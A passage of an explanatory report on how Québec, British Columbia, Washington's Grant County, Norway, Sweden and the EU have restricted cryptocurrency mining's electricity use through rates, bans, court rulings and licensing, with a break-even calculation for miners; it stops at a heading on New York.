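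Hydro-Québec did not withdraw its proposal after the ruling, according to MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). Jocelyn Allard, who heads an association of large industrial customers that had supported the companies in court, said the government could already refuse any project above 5 megawatts without changing the rates. The rate case, R-4333-2026, was still undecided in early December 2026, after the proposed start date of 1 November. The Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) shows that hearings took place in the first nine days of October and that more were due between 7 and 18 December.

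### When a rate works as a ban

A price stops mining when a kilowatt-hour costs more than a machine can earn with it. To find what it earns, divide the network's income for a day by the electricity that the whole network would use in that day if everybody had the same machines:

$$r = \frac{C \times P}{H \times e \times 0.024}$$

Here r is the revenue per kilowatt-hour, C the number of coins miners receive per day, P the price of a coin, H the network's hash rate in trillions of guesses per second, and e the energy in joules the machine needs for a trillion guesses. Multiplying H by e gives the network's power in watts, and multiplying by 0.024 converts watts into kilowatt-hours per day.

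Since the 2024 halving, the network has issued about 450 new coins a day. As round numbers for illustration, assume a coin price of $100,000 and a hash rate of a billion trillion guesses per second, about the level reached in late 2025. If every machine needed 20 joules per trillion guesses, the network would draw 20 billion watts, or 480 million kilowatt-hours a day. Its daily income of $45 million would come to 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

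The next table repeats the calculation for three machines and gives the coin price at which each would just cover its electricity cost. Good new machines in 2025 needed about 15 joules, and many older ones still running needed about 30.

| Joules per trillion guesses | Revenue per kWh at $100,000 a coin | Coin price needed at 6.6 cents | At 15 cents | At 19.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.5 cents | $53,000 | $120,000 | $156,000 |
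| 20 | 9.4 cents | $70,000 | $160,000 | $208,000 |
| 30 | 6.3 cents | $106,000 | $240,000 | $312,000 |

On these figures, a mine on the current rate makes money with all but the oldest machines. At 15 cents every machine in the table loses money, and at 19.5 cents the losses are larger. The calculation leaves out transaction fees, which would raise revenue slightly, and the cost of machines, buildings and staff, which would lower profit by much more. The electricity price that would deter a company from building a mine is therefore lower than the price that would make it close an existing one.

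Under the current rate, a large mine that shuts down still pays a monthly charge on at least 75% of its highest winter demand over the previous year, so to decide from hour to hour whether to run, its owner need only compare revenue with the energy price. Under the proposed rate, the energy price alone would be 13.1 cents, more than even the best machine in the table earns.

A rise in the coin price would help miners only temporarily. Higher income would lead miners to add machines, which would raise the hash rate and reduce what each kilowatt-hour earns. If miners elsewhere pay 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and just break even, a mine paying 19.5 cents could break even only with machines that use a third of the electricity per guess, and its rivals could buy the same machines. The proposed rate would therefore make Québec a poor place to mine at almost any long-run coin price, as long as power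 stays cheaper elsewhere.

Over shorter periods, the same electricity price can fail to deter miners at all. In November 2021 a coin sold for about $75,000, the network issued 900 coins a day, and the hash rate was about 160 million trillion guesses per second. A machine needing 30 joules per trillion guesses, among the best then on sale, earned about 59 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used. The 15-cent deterrent rate would have used up about a quarter of that, and the 50 cents now proposed for unauthorised use would still have left a small margin. The block's limit in megawatts, by contrast, does not change with the price of Bitcoin.

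## May a public utility refuse one kind of customer?

A public utility in British Columbia may refuse miners, because the cabinet has lifted the utility's duty to serve them and the courts have upheld that decision. The province put its halt in place in a week without a hearing, whereas Québec's regulator heard twelve days of evidence and argument before it limited mining. In Washington State, a public power district charged miners more and put them behind other applicants instead of refusing them, and federal courts dismissed the miners' challenge. Judges in both British Columbia and Washington left the choice of which industries to favour largely to elected officials.

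### From a pause to a ban

B.C. Hydro provides about 95% of British Columbia's electricity service. Its long-term plan, filed in December 2021, predicted a surplus of electricity until about 2031, but the utility had gathered the data for it before miners began applying for connections in large numbers. The government was counting on that surplus to replace fossil fuels. In October 2022 B.C. Hydro sent the energy ministry details of the mines it already served and those waiting for a connection. On 21 December the cabinet gave the Utilities Commission ten days to relieve B.C. Hydro of its duty to connect new mines for 18 months, and the Commission did so on 28 December.

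The 21 halted projects would have used 11.7 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 1.1 million homes at the household average B.C. Hydro gave in court. The utility has 2 million residential customers. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault understates the projects' demand by comparing it with the needs of hundreds of thousands of homes. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia noted that 2.5 million megawatt-hours would take almost half the expected output of Site C, a dam then under construction for some C$16 billion, so the 21 projects would have needed the output of more than two such dams.

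The ministry did not finish a permanent policy in the first 18 months. In May 2024 the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia (2024) added a section to the Utilities Commission Act that lets the cabinet regulate or prohibit electricity service for mining. Josie Osborne, then the energy minister, said miners used a lot of energy and created very few local jobs (Government of British Columbia, 2024). On 28 June, the day the pause ran out, the cabinet used the new power to stop connections for another 18 months.

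On 20 October 2025 the Government of British Columbia announced a permanent ban. Its news release, *New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line* (2025), cited mining's "disproportionate energy consumption and limited economic benefit". The ban took effect the same day, when the government deleted the words in the 2024 regulation that ended the prohibition after 18 months. The prohibition would otherwise have expired about ten weeks later.

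The government tabled a bill on the same day, but the ban did not depend on it, because the 2024 act already let the cabinet prohibit service "indefinitely". The bill dealt mainly with a new transmission line to the north coast and passed by 47 votes to 46, with the Speaker siding with the government, according to CKPG Today's *Billion Dollar Project* (2025). It became law on 27 November (Government of British Columbia, 2025). The final version keeps the cabinet's power over mining and adds similar powers over data centres and hydrogen made for export (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2025).

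The ban is narrower than the announcement suggested. It applies only to B.C. Hydro, not to the other utilities, which provide about 5% of the province's service. It also exempts small mines, so a mine drawing 2 megawatts, with several hundred machines, can still request power. Any later cabinet can amend the regulation.

### The duty to serve everybody

A utility accepts an obligation to serve in exchange for the exclusive right to sell power in an area and a chance to earn a fair return. Canadian courts call this bargain the regulatory compact.

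British Columbia's Utilities Commission Act requires a utility to supply any premises within 200 metres of its lines if the owner or occupier asks. The Commission can order the utility to supply premises further away, and can make the applicant pay for the extension. The Commission may release a utility from the 200-metre duty, but only after a hearing and for proper cause.

Utilities treat customers differently all the time, since a factory and a household pay different rates. The act forbids only undue discrimination, and it requires the same terms for customers in "substantially similar" circumstances. In Conifex's case, the judges looked at how earlier courts and regulators had drawn the line:

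| Place and year | Difference in treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, 1893 | The city denied federal buildings a discount on water | Unlawful |
| Hamilton, 1907 | The city charged distilleries more for water | Unlawful |
| Cornwall, 1951 | The city cut off a rendering plant's water because people objected to the smell | Unlawful |
| British Columbia, 1972 | B.C. Hydro demanded deposits from customers with weak finances | Unlawful |
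| British Columbia, 2015 | B.C. Hydro proposed a special rate for ships that plug in while docked | Allowed |
| British Columbia, 2017 | Campaigners proposed a lower rate for people on low incomes | Not allowed |

The ships could have their own rate because they use electricity in an unusual way. A low income does not by itself change how somebody uses electricity, so the Commission would not treat it as a reason for a different rate. The Cornwall case was the most useful to miners because it involved a city that had withheld a public service from a business whose neighbours disliked it.

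### Conifex's challenge

Conifex, a forestry company, planned four computing sites in northern British Columbia, to mine cryptocurrency at first and do other work later. It abandoned one early and scaled the Mackenzie project down from at least 30 megawatts to 3, with room to grow to 25. It planned to build the other two, 150-megawatt sites at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek, in three equal stages. Conifex applied for them in April 2022 and signed agreements for the first studies in June. The cabinet's direction listed both among four large projects that B.C. Hydro was to pause.

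Conifex did not appeal the Commission's order. It asked the province's Supreme Court to find the cabinet's direction invalid, and it made three main arguments:

1. The cabinet may direct the Commission to use only the powers that the Commission has, and the Commission has no power to discriminate between customers according to what they do with their electricity.
2. The direction defeated the purpose of the act, which is to make utilities serve everybody fairly.
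3. The Commission cannot lift the duty to serve without a hearing, so the cabinet could not order it to do so.

Justice Tammen dismissed the case on 2 February 2024. He accepted that the cabinet could direct the Commission only in the use of its existing powers, and only in ways consistent with the act. But he found that the Commission could have suspended service to mines itself, because they used vast amounts of power almost around the clock and B.C. Hydro had no comparable customers. The Commission did not need to hold a hearing first, because the act requires it to obey a cabinet direction "despite" the act's other provisions, including the rule on hearings. Conifex also argued that the government should have consulted Indigenous peoples, but Tammen held that the company had no standing to raise this.

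The Court of Appeal agreed with the result on 3 March 2025. Under a 2024 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada, a court asks only whether the cabinet could reasonably believe the law allowed what it did. Justice Riley, writing for all three judges, therefore did not consider whether the pause was wise or would work.

Riley gave two separate reasons for saying yes. First, even if the rule against undue discrimination bound the cabinet, as Conifex argued, mining's demand for electricity was different enough to justify different treatment. Second, Riley held that the rule did not bind the cabinet. The Commission regulates utilities, while the cabinet sets energy policy, so the cabinet may direct the Commission for reasons the Commission could not use on its own. On this view, the pause would have been lawful even if it discriminated unduly, as long as it served the act's wider aim of meeting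 the public's energy needs.

The second reason is much broader, because it would cover even an industry with ordinary electricity use. A government would still have to connect its decision to energy needs, but it would not have to show that the industry cost more to serve than others.

### Did mining really cost other customers more?

Conifex's best factual argument was that its projects could not raise other customers' bills. B.C. Hydro's rules required Conifex to pay any extra cost of connecting its sites, and the utility did not have to connect them until it was able to. Riley answered that this assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. Although Conifex would pay for its connection, a large rise in total demand could force B.C. Hydro into unplanned spending and raise rates for everyone.

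A detail in the government's 2025 announcement supports Riley. Under B.C. Hydro's tariff, industrial customers who need more than 150 megawatts pay the full cost of new generation and of upgrades to the main transmission lines. Conifex had asked for exactly 150 megawatts at each site. If the same threshold applied in 2022, the company would not automatically have paid for the extra power stations its mines might have required.

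The size of the requests and how suddenly they arrived were stronger grounds for refusal than the comparisons with other customers or the constant demand. Tammen noted that Conifex's two projects combined would use more than twice as much as any of B.C. Hydro's nine largest customer sites. Each Conifex site would have used about 1.25 million megawatt-hours a year, against a little under 1 million at most for the largest existing site. Conifex objected to such comparisons, and Riley replied that comparing any truly unusual customer with others would invite the same complaint. Constant demand is a weak reason for refusing a customer because steady use usually costs less to serve per kilowatt-hour than use that peaks on winter evenings.

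By 2025 the government no longer based its case on how miners used electricity. Industrial projects in B.C. Hydro's queue wanted almost 6,800 megawatts, nearly five times what the halted miners had requested. The government promised not to limit power for mineral mines, gas, forestry or manufacturing, because it said they bring jobs and public revenue. It complained that B.C. Hydro had to serve applicants first-come, first-served, without considering what they would use the power for. The 2024 act had already made it lawful to consider this for at least one use, by letting the cabinet single out electricity supplied "for the purpose of cryptocurrency mining". A miner refused today therefore could not rely on Conifex's first argument.

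A refusal based on use also depends on what the customer says it will do. In May 2024 Conifex told B.C. Hydro that it wanted to serve AI companies at both sites, and claimed that its applications needed no changes. Because of this new plan, the appeal was not moot. The province argued that it was, since the original pause had expired, but Riley thought a win might help Conifex recover its places in the queue. B.C. Hydro said that restoring them might be impossible because other projects could have moved up. Riley left that dispute to the Utilities Commission. A later regulation on power for data centres excludes mining projects from its definition of an AI data centre.

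### Grant County's separate rate

Grant County, in central Washington, has some of the cheapest electricity in the United States, most of it from dams on the Columbia River. Grant PUD, a public utility district, sells the electricity, and the county's voters elect the commissioners who set its rates. The Columbia Basin Herald's *Grant PUD establishes new rate class* (2018) reports that from the summer of 2017 the district received 125 requests for more than 2,000 megawatts, about three-quarters of them from cryptocurrency firms. Its customers were using an average of 600 megawatts. The miners later told the court that the district had inflated the demand by not checking which applicants were serious. This is plausible, since an inquiry costs little.

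Staff proposed a new class of customer called "evolving industries", whose name does not mention cryptocurrency. They would put an industry into the class after weighing three risks, described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020):

- New regulation might make the industry unviable.
- The value of its main product might collapse.
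- The industry might take up too much of the district's load. Staff would start to look at this once its existing and requested demand passed 5% of the total, or about 30 megawatts.

The district worried that its other customers would bear the costs if the miners left. Under one of its contracts, more retail demand would commit it permanently to buying more power. If the miners then closed, it would have to sell the surplus, perhaps at a loss, and the remaining customers would pay for that loss and for any lines and substations built to serve the mines.

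In August 2018 the commissioners adopted the new rate and a two-queue system that serves traditional customers before anyone in the evolving class. Northwest News Network reported that the rate would rise in three steps to 13.7 cents a kilowatt-hour for small miners and 7.9 cents for large ones. The second queue may have mattered as much as the price, because a miner willing to pay could still wait indefinitely if traditional customers kept applying and the district had little capacity to spare.

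Neighbouring Chelan County halted miners' applications while it worked out a rate for them, according to The Daily Herald's *Washington utility increases power rates for bitcoin mining*.

### Why the miners lost in federal court

Several mining companies sued in December 2018. Judge Rosanna Malouf Peterson refused to block the rate while the case continued, and an appeals court agreed in November 2019. As the law blog Internet Cases explains, a threat of bankruptcy can justify an injunction, but the miners had not offered competent evidence that the rate would drive them out of business. Peterson dismissed their federal claims in March 2020, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal a year later.

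| Federal claim | What the miners argued | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate commerce | If other utilities copied the rate, miners could not survive | The rule stops states from favouring local firms, and the rate treated local and outside firms alike |
| Substantive due process | The rate destroyed the value of their investments | The Constitution does not protect profits or a particular electricity price |
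| Procedural due process | Only miners paid the rate, so they were entitled to a proper hearing | The district had given them enough opportunity to be heard |
| Federal Power Act | Dams with a federal licence must charge nondiscriminatory rates | Customers cannot sue under that part of the act |

The two courts rejected the third claim for different reasons. Peterson held that the miners had no property interest in a fair rate, and that in any case setting rates is like making a law, which does not require individual hearings. She saw merit in the argument that a rule aimed at so few people resembles a judgment against them, but the Supreme Court had treated rate-setting as legislation since 1908. In *Cytline, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that she was wrong on one point, because customers of Washington's public utilities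 do have a right to rates that are not arbitrary. The miners still lost because the district had given notice, discussed the plan at eleven public meetings, taken comments and met with them in person.

No court decided whether the rate discriminated unfairly under state law, the question closest to Conifex's. Washington law requires the district's rates to be fair and nondiscriminatory, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1978 that customers cannot sue to enforce this requirement. The state's utilities commission does not review the district's rates, and the federal energy regulator has no jurisdiction over them. Peterson dismissed the state claims without deciding them, so the miners could still try a state court. Their only other option was to try to persuade the commissioners or the voters.

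An industry could leave the class. Schweizer (2021) reported in *Cryptocurrency rates subject of Grant PUD commission discussion* that by January 2021 demand from miners had fallen so far that they no longer qualified for it. The higher rate and the 2018 drop in Bitcoin's price may each have caused some of that fall. Two years later, the commissioners put mining back in the class at a slightly lower rate.

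Grant PUD's *Large Power Solutions* says that the district relies on signed statements from customers and reviews of their demand to enforce a rate based on use. If any of the load at a site is mining, the district charges the higher rate for all of it unless the owner buys a separate meter for the mining machines. The rate was still in force in 2026. The Columbia Basin Herald lists a 10.6% increase for the class that year, against 3.4% for households, though the increases were slightly larger for large general customers and fast chargers for electric cars.

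### Other Canadian provinces

Manitoba's government suspended new grid connections for mining in November 2022, a month before British Columbia, while it considered new rules. New Brunswick's provincial utility, N.B. Power, also paused new mines during a review, according to Electricity Forum. Riley mentioned Manitoba's suspension in March 2025 without saying it had ended, but it is unclear whether either pause was still in force in late 2026.

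Newfoundland and Labrador's cabinet went further, because its order affected a mine that was already running. The order exempted the provincial utility from supplying miners with firm power. Miners could still get surplus electricity when available, but forecasts showed none that the utility could guarantee. The mine's owner, Blockchain, challenged the regulator's decision to apply the order to it, but not the order itself. A court rejected the challenge in 2025. Blake notes in *Electricity supply for cryptocurrency mining* that the result was the same as in Conifex's case, although this mine was already built.

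### The procedure each kind of refusal needs

A cabinet can copy British Columbia's 2022 pause only if the law lets it give the regulator binding orders. It then needs evidence, but it does not have to hold a hearing or publish its reasons. If it gives no reasons, judges look at the information it had at the time. In British Columbia, the figures that B.C. Hydro sent to the ministry in October 2022 helped to show that the pause was reasonable. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that cabinet directions to the regulator are fairly common in the province and have sometimes been controversial.

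The Commission could have reached the same result on its own, but only after a hearing, which would have taken longer and let Conifex question B.C. Hydro's claims about cost, as miners could question Hydro-Québec's before the Régie. Riley's second reason also makes a cabinet direction attractive, because the Commission would have to justify any difference in treatment by how customers use electricity, while the cabinet may consider wider policy.

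A halt without an end date probably needs legislation. Tammen thought so, although the remark was not necessary to his decision and the Court of Appeal did not rule on it. Three months later, the province's legislature granted the power to impose one. It also let the cabinet set miners' rates directly and removed the usual right to challenge such rates in the Court of Appeal. Québec's cabinet lost in court when it tried to set a minimum rate for miners without such a power.

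Washington's elected commissioners needed only to give notice, hold public meetings and state a reason for treating the customer class differently. But the Ninth Circuit said its ruling was not precedent, and the case was about a price and a place in a queue, so it gives little guidance on whether an American utility could refuse miners altogether.

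## What did Norway propose, and what became of it?

On 20 June 2025 Norway's government said it would study a temporary halt on new data centres that mine cryptocurrency with proof of work, the most power-intensive technology. By early December 2026, almost eighteen months later, it had adopted no such halt and there was no public sign of a draft, even though Parliament had urged it on. British Columbia's cabinet, by comparison, stopped new connections within a week. In November 2026 Norway's government instead announced a licensing scheme for all data centres, which is meant to keep new mines out but will not be ready before August 2027.

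### The statement of June 2025

The government had promised a study for that autumn, which it assigned to the ministry in charge of planning law, according to Finansavisen's *Regjeringen vil innføre forbud mot kryptoutvinning* (2025). News coverage made the plan sound firmer, with Rasmussen reporting for Reuters that Norway aimed to impose the ban and could introduce it that autumn.

Karianne Tung, then the minister for digitalisation, said the government wanted to limit mining "as much as possible" because it used a lot of power and brought local communities few jobs and little income. Terje Aasland, the energy minister, was more worried about the grid. Grid companies had told him that more and more miners wanted to connect despite its limited capacity, and he said enough small miners together would be an enormous burden. *Norway Mulls Crypto Mining Ban to Protect Energy Supply This Autumn*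 (Avetisyan, 2025) quotes the official aim as freeing up "power, network capacity and area for other purposes".

The proposal covered only new mines, so existing ones could expect to continue operating. That year Stortinget, Norway's parliament, considered a motion to begin winding down all existing mining by September. Tung replied, in a letter published by Stortinget, that there was no basis for doing so before anyone had studied a ban. The only new requirement for existing mines was that, from 1 July 2025, data centres had to report how much of their electricity went to mining.

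### How a ban became thinkable

Norway first acted against miners through tax. Since 2016, data centres drawing more than half a megawatt had paid a reduced electricity tax, which in 2018 was 0.48 øre a kilowatt-hour against the ordinary 16.58 øre (100 øre make a krone). In late 2018 a budget agreement took the reduced rate away from miners. The difference between the two rates was roughly 2 US cents a kilowatt-hour, or about 14 million kroner a year for a 10-megawatt mine running all year. The 2023 budget ended the reduced rate for every data centre, and the finance minister gave the growth of mining as one of the reasons. Unlike Québec's deterrent rate, the ordinary rate was one that most other businesses already paid.

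In 2022 Norway's governing Labour and Centre parties voted down a proposed ban on cryptocurrency mining. They did not want a ban that applied only in Norway, and they thought it wrong in principle to treat data centres differently based on political judgments about their usefulness. Two years later Tung and Aasland told a newspaper that Norway would "close the door" on mining. But their bill only required data centres to register, as NRK's *Kritikk mot regjeringa for misvisande informasjon om kryptoforbod* reports. Tung then said that closing the door was an ambition and that it was not possible to ban individual industries.

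The register proved useful. The Norwegian government's consultation paper, *Høringsnotat*, had argued that the authorities needed an overview of the industry, including miners. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and cover commercial operators and any data centre with an electricity subscription above 0.5 megawatts. By January 2026, 88 data centres had registered, and eight of them used between 30% and 100% of their electricity for mining. Digi.no's *Strøm nok til hele Stavanger går med til å lage kryptovaluta* gives a later count of nine mining data centres out of 106, with a combined 183 megawatts.

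Digi.no describes those 183 megawatts as 20% of the electricity that goes to data centres, but they are 20% of the power the centres subscribe to. Most data centres use much less than their subscription, while mines run almost constantly. At full power all year, 183 megawatts would use 1.6 million megawatt-hours. The national energy regulator estimates that all Norwegian data centres use about 3 million, according to Qazinform's *Norway moves to license data centers as AI demand strains power grid*. Mining could therefore account for as much as half of the electricity used. That is an upper limit, because the 183 megawatts are operators' own estimates of what they will use for mining, and at least one large site has since stopped. The government estimated the share at a third for 2023.

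A ban also needed a political distinction between cryptocurrency miners and other data centre operators, which the national data centre strategy provided in the summer of 2025. The Norwegian Government's *The data centre industry* separates the "ordinary" industry, which Norway wants to attract, from the cryptocurrency industry. The governing parties had rejected this kind of distinction in 2022.

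### Why the halt would be temporary and cover only new mines

Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. It must therefore respect the free movement of goods, services, people and capital, and the right of companies from other member countries to set up in Norway. A rule that makes this harder can count as a restriction even if it treats Norwegian and foreign companies alike. The state then has to show three things:

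1. The rule serves a legitimate public aim, and a purely economic aim does not count.
2. The rule is suited to that aim, which courts take to mean that the state pursues the aim consistently.
3. A milder rule would not do.

Tung's complaint about jobs and local income is an economic argument, so it does little to meet the first requirement. Aasland's complaint about an overloaded grid meets it much better. The second requirement is harder to meet. Data centre operators have requested about 34,000 megawatts of grid capacity, according to Rystad Energy, and the mines now running use about half a per cent of that amount. A company refused permission to mine could ask why Norway saves electricity by turning it away while welcoming far larger users. The government could answer that hospitals and banks need data centres, while nothing in Norway depends on a Bitcoin mine.

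The third requirement explains the wording of the proposal. Tung had told Parliament that a measure milder than a total ban would be easier to reconcile with the EEA agreement. The proposed halt was temporary, exempted existing mines and covered only the most power-intensive technology. Tung told the press that an "eternal" ban would probably be too intrusive, but that a temporary one could last a very long time.

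She could say that because the government had chosen to use a state planning provision under the Planning and Building Act. After consulting the municipalities affected, the government can use such a provision to forbid specified kinds of building for up to ten years, and then extend the ban by up to five years at a time. Norway used an earlier version of this power in 1999 to halt new shopping centres for five years. In November 2026 the Socialist Left Party proposed doing the same for data centres, as Digi.no's *Nytt datasenterforslag* (2026) reported.

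The tool controls building work, so it doesn't stop an existing data centre from switching to mining by changing its machines. Québec dealt with this problem through the electricity rate.

### Parliament's requests and the missing rule

Parliament (Stortinget) had asked for a study before the government offered one. In 2024, everyone on the energy committee except the Liberal member wanted to restrict mining, according to the committee's report, and Parliament set a deadline.

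| Date | Request or promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Parliament asks for a study of a ban on mining, due with the budget for 2025 | The deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The government promises to study a temporary halt in the autumn | No study published |
| Late 2025 | The budget agreement asks for a proposal to go out for consultation as soon as possible | No consultation opened |
| 16 December 2025 | Tung says the planning provision should be ready early in 2026 | No provision published |
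| 12 March 2026 | Parliament asks for a proposal to ban new mines | No proposal by early December |
| 9 November 2026 | The government announces licensing for all data centres | Details due by August 2027 |

Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), the committee report behind the March vote, shows that Labour members joined six other parties in asking the Labour government for a ban. A wider licensing system did not get a majority that time.

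The government has not said publicly why the planning provision never appeared. Tung's letter of December 2025 to Parliament, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* (2025), shows some of the difficulty. In most of it, she argued against licensing. She wrote that a shortage of grid capacity or power should be addressed through energy policy rather than by keeping one group of customers out of the electricity market, and she thought usefulness to society was too vague to write into law. Yet a page later she promised to keep cryptocurrency miners out, treating the difference between mining and ordinary data centres as so basic that it needed no general definition of usefulness.

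The same letter describes Norway's version of the obligation to serve. Under the Energy Act, grid companies must offer a connection to everyone who wants one, on objective and non-discriminatory terms. If the existing lines lack the capacity, the company must plan and build new ones without undue delay. Priority in the queue depends on how far a project has advanced, whatever its purpose. A planning ban would have left these rules in place and stopped miners earlier, by preventing them from building.

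TechRadar reported in November 2026 that Norway had "already imposed" a temporary ban on new mines (*We want data centers in Norway*). This looks like a misreading of the 2025 announcement, since Parliament would have had little reason to ask for a ban in March 2026 if there had already been one. Viseth (2026), in *Dette lukter det søksmål av*, a commentary in a Norwegian engineering magazine, says the government had been trying without success for several years to keep cryptocurrency out.

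### Licensing instead of a mining ban

As late as July 2026, Tung rejected a licensing system and warned that it might breach EEA rules, according to Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026). By November Torgeir Micaelsen had replaced her, and he announced a licensing system. Viseth thinks the government chose licensing over simply moving data centres to the back of the queue, as Denmark did, partly because licensing can allow some data centres while excluding miners.

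Licensing has an advantage over a mining ban under EEA law because the state does not have to defend a rule written only for miners. Every data centre has to show that it is useful, and miners are one group that fails. But licensing restricts far more companies, so far more have reason to challenge it.

It also affects existing mines, because data centres already in operation will need licences. Viseth expects lawsuits over this. In 2010 the state lost in Norway's Supreme Court after an earlier Labour-led government retroactively changed how shipping companies were taxed. The government has promised generous transitional arrangements, but Rystad Energy says existing mines could face restrictions once these run out.

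The government also wants to abolish grid companies' duty to connect everyone. Since 1 July 2026, the Energy Act has let it order grid companies to prioritise certain customers for reasons of national security, according to the law firm CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). Abolishing the duty would go much further, and Viseth finds it hard to see why the government waited so long.

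The restraint now in effect on new mines is the grid operator's pause on reservations, which applies to all data centres. Projects that already hold a reservation keep it but need technical approval before they connect. The Socialist Left Party wants every unbuilt data centre held back until licensing starts, according to Nejad's *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* (2026). In its announcement, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), the government says only that it "aims to" introduce the licensing scheme.

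### What happened when Hadsel's mine closed

In September 2024, a Bitcoin mine shut down in Hadsel, a municipality on the islands of Vesterålen in northern Norway, after years of noise complaints from neighbours. The mine had used about 80 million kilowatt-hours a year and provided about a fifth of the income of Noranett, the local grid company. Noranett warned that the average household would pay 2,500 to 3,000 kroner more a year, roughly $235 to $280.

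Norwegians pay separately for electricity and for the grid that carries it, and the grid charge was the one that would rise. A grid company's costs hardly fall when a customer leaves, because the lines and transformers are still there. If those costs are 100 million kroner a year, and the mine pays 20 million, the other customers pay 80 million. Once the mine has gone, they must cover nearly the whole 100 million, which raises their grid charges by up to 25%.

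The mine in Hadsel had been lowering the part of its neighbours' bills that covers power lines, whereas the mines in Plattsburgh raised other people's bills by using up a fixed quota of cheap power. The Hadsel mine may have raised the wholesale price of electricity slightly, but its average demand of about 9 megawatts was too small to move a regional market much. Whether a mine raises or lowers its neighbours' bills thus depends on whether the area is short of power or has spare capacity on its lines.

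Noranett's figure was a forecast, and the loss may be temporary. Another business that took over the capacity would help pay for the lines, and much of Norway now has a long queue for capacity. Some mining companies are already converting their sites to AI. A halt on new mines avoids this loss because it takes no existing customer off the grid. But the motion to wind down all existing mining would have risked repeating Hadsel's experience wherever a mine was the local grid's largest customer.

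### Sweden and the European Union

Sweden has acted against miners only through tax. In July 2023 it ended a 98% discount on the energy tax for data centres, which raised the tax from 0.6 öre to 36 öre a kilowatt-hour, an increase of a little over 3 US cents. At the coin price and hash rate of that summer, a machine needing 30 joules per trillion guesses earned about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the higher tax took about a third of its revenue. The change covered all data centres, which avoided arguments about which ones were useful. It was also legally safer than a ban, because EU rules restrict tax breaks for selected industries and a government does not need to justify withdrawing one.

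In November 2021, the heads of Sweden's financial supervisor and environmental protection agency had gone further, calling for an EU-wide ban on proof-of-work mining and for Sweden to stop new mines in the meantime. Norway's government said it would consider supporting a European ban. A common rule would have answered the main objection in Norway, that the country would be acting alone.

The European Parliament came closest to restricting proof of work while drafting MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto-assets. One draft would have required cryptocurrencies to meet minimum environmental standards before anyone could offer them or admit them to trading in the EU. Bitcoin could hardly have met them without giving up proof of work. On 14 March 2022 the economic affairs committee rejected the clause by 32 votes to 24. The regulation that became law in 2023 instead requires issuers and trading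 platforms to disclose the environmental effects of the currencies they deal in.

The rejected clause would have restricted sales of the coins in Europe rather than miners' electricity supply. A mine in Hadsel could have kept running and sold its coins elsewhere, but losing European buyers might have lowered the coin's price and so reduced what miners everywhere could afford to spend on electricity, which none of the national measures could do.

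## Did the moratoria reduce mining, or move it?

A mine that New York or Québec turns away can open elsewhere, and miners as a group earn the same number of new coins wherever they work. No published study isolates the effect of any of these moratoria on the amount or location of mining. The partial evidence suggests that British Columbia and Québec kept out large projects, that New York's law stopped few mines if any, and that mining worldwide kept growing until the end of 2025. The best measurement of relocation is for China's 2021 ban, where mining that moved to the United States offset about a third of the ban's effect.

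### How researchers locate miners

At the network's recent size, a single machine working alone would win a block about once every two centuries on average. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their customers' guesses and share out the coins. A pool can see each customer's internet address, which gives a rough location.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used this information to build the most widely used map of mining. Partner pools send the centre their customers' total hash rate by country, and the centre scales the totals up to the whole network. These pools have averaged only 32% to 38% of the network's hash rate, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China. Some miners also hide their location by routing their traffic through another country. The map has persistently given Germany and Ireland high shares, although the centre knows of no significant mining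 in either. China's share fell to almost zero in July 2021, after the government banned mining, but was back above 20% in September. Miners could hardly have built that many hidden sites in a month, so some had probably kept mining and hidden their location.

The map's dates are a bigger problem for judging the moratoria. The map starts in September 2019, after Québec and Plattsburgh imposed their 2018 halts, and ends in January 2022, ten months before New York's law. It therefore gives no before-and-after comparison for any of them.

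Newer estimates come from Hashrate Index, the data service of Luxor, a company that sells software and services to miners. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and use of the software that runs them. Norway's register of data centres allows a rough check. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts Norway at about 16 exahashes per second in mid-2026 (an exahash is a million trillion guesses). Even if every machine needed only 15 joules per trillion guesses, as good new ones did in 2025, that would take 240 megawatts. The register lists mining data centres with a combined expected use of 183 megawatts. Either Luxor's estimate is at least 30% too high, or the register misses some mines.

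The United States has no better official count. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, used two methods. It first multiplied Cambridge's estimate of the US share of mining in January 2022, about 38%, by Cambridge's range for the whole network's electricity use in 2023. The result was 25 to 91 million megawatt-hours, or 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's consumption. The EIA then searched company reports and news articles and found 137 mines. The 101 mines with known maximum demand totaled 10,275 megawatts and would use about 70 million megawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80% of capacity.

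Both figures are snapshots, and the EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 mines. It started a compulsory survey in February 2024, but the survey stopped after mining companies sued, according to Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Miners Need to Report their Energy Use*. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better tracking of mines among the federal government's options.

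### Did miners leave New York?

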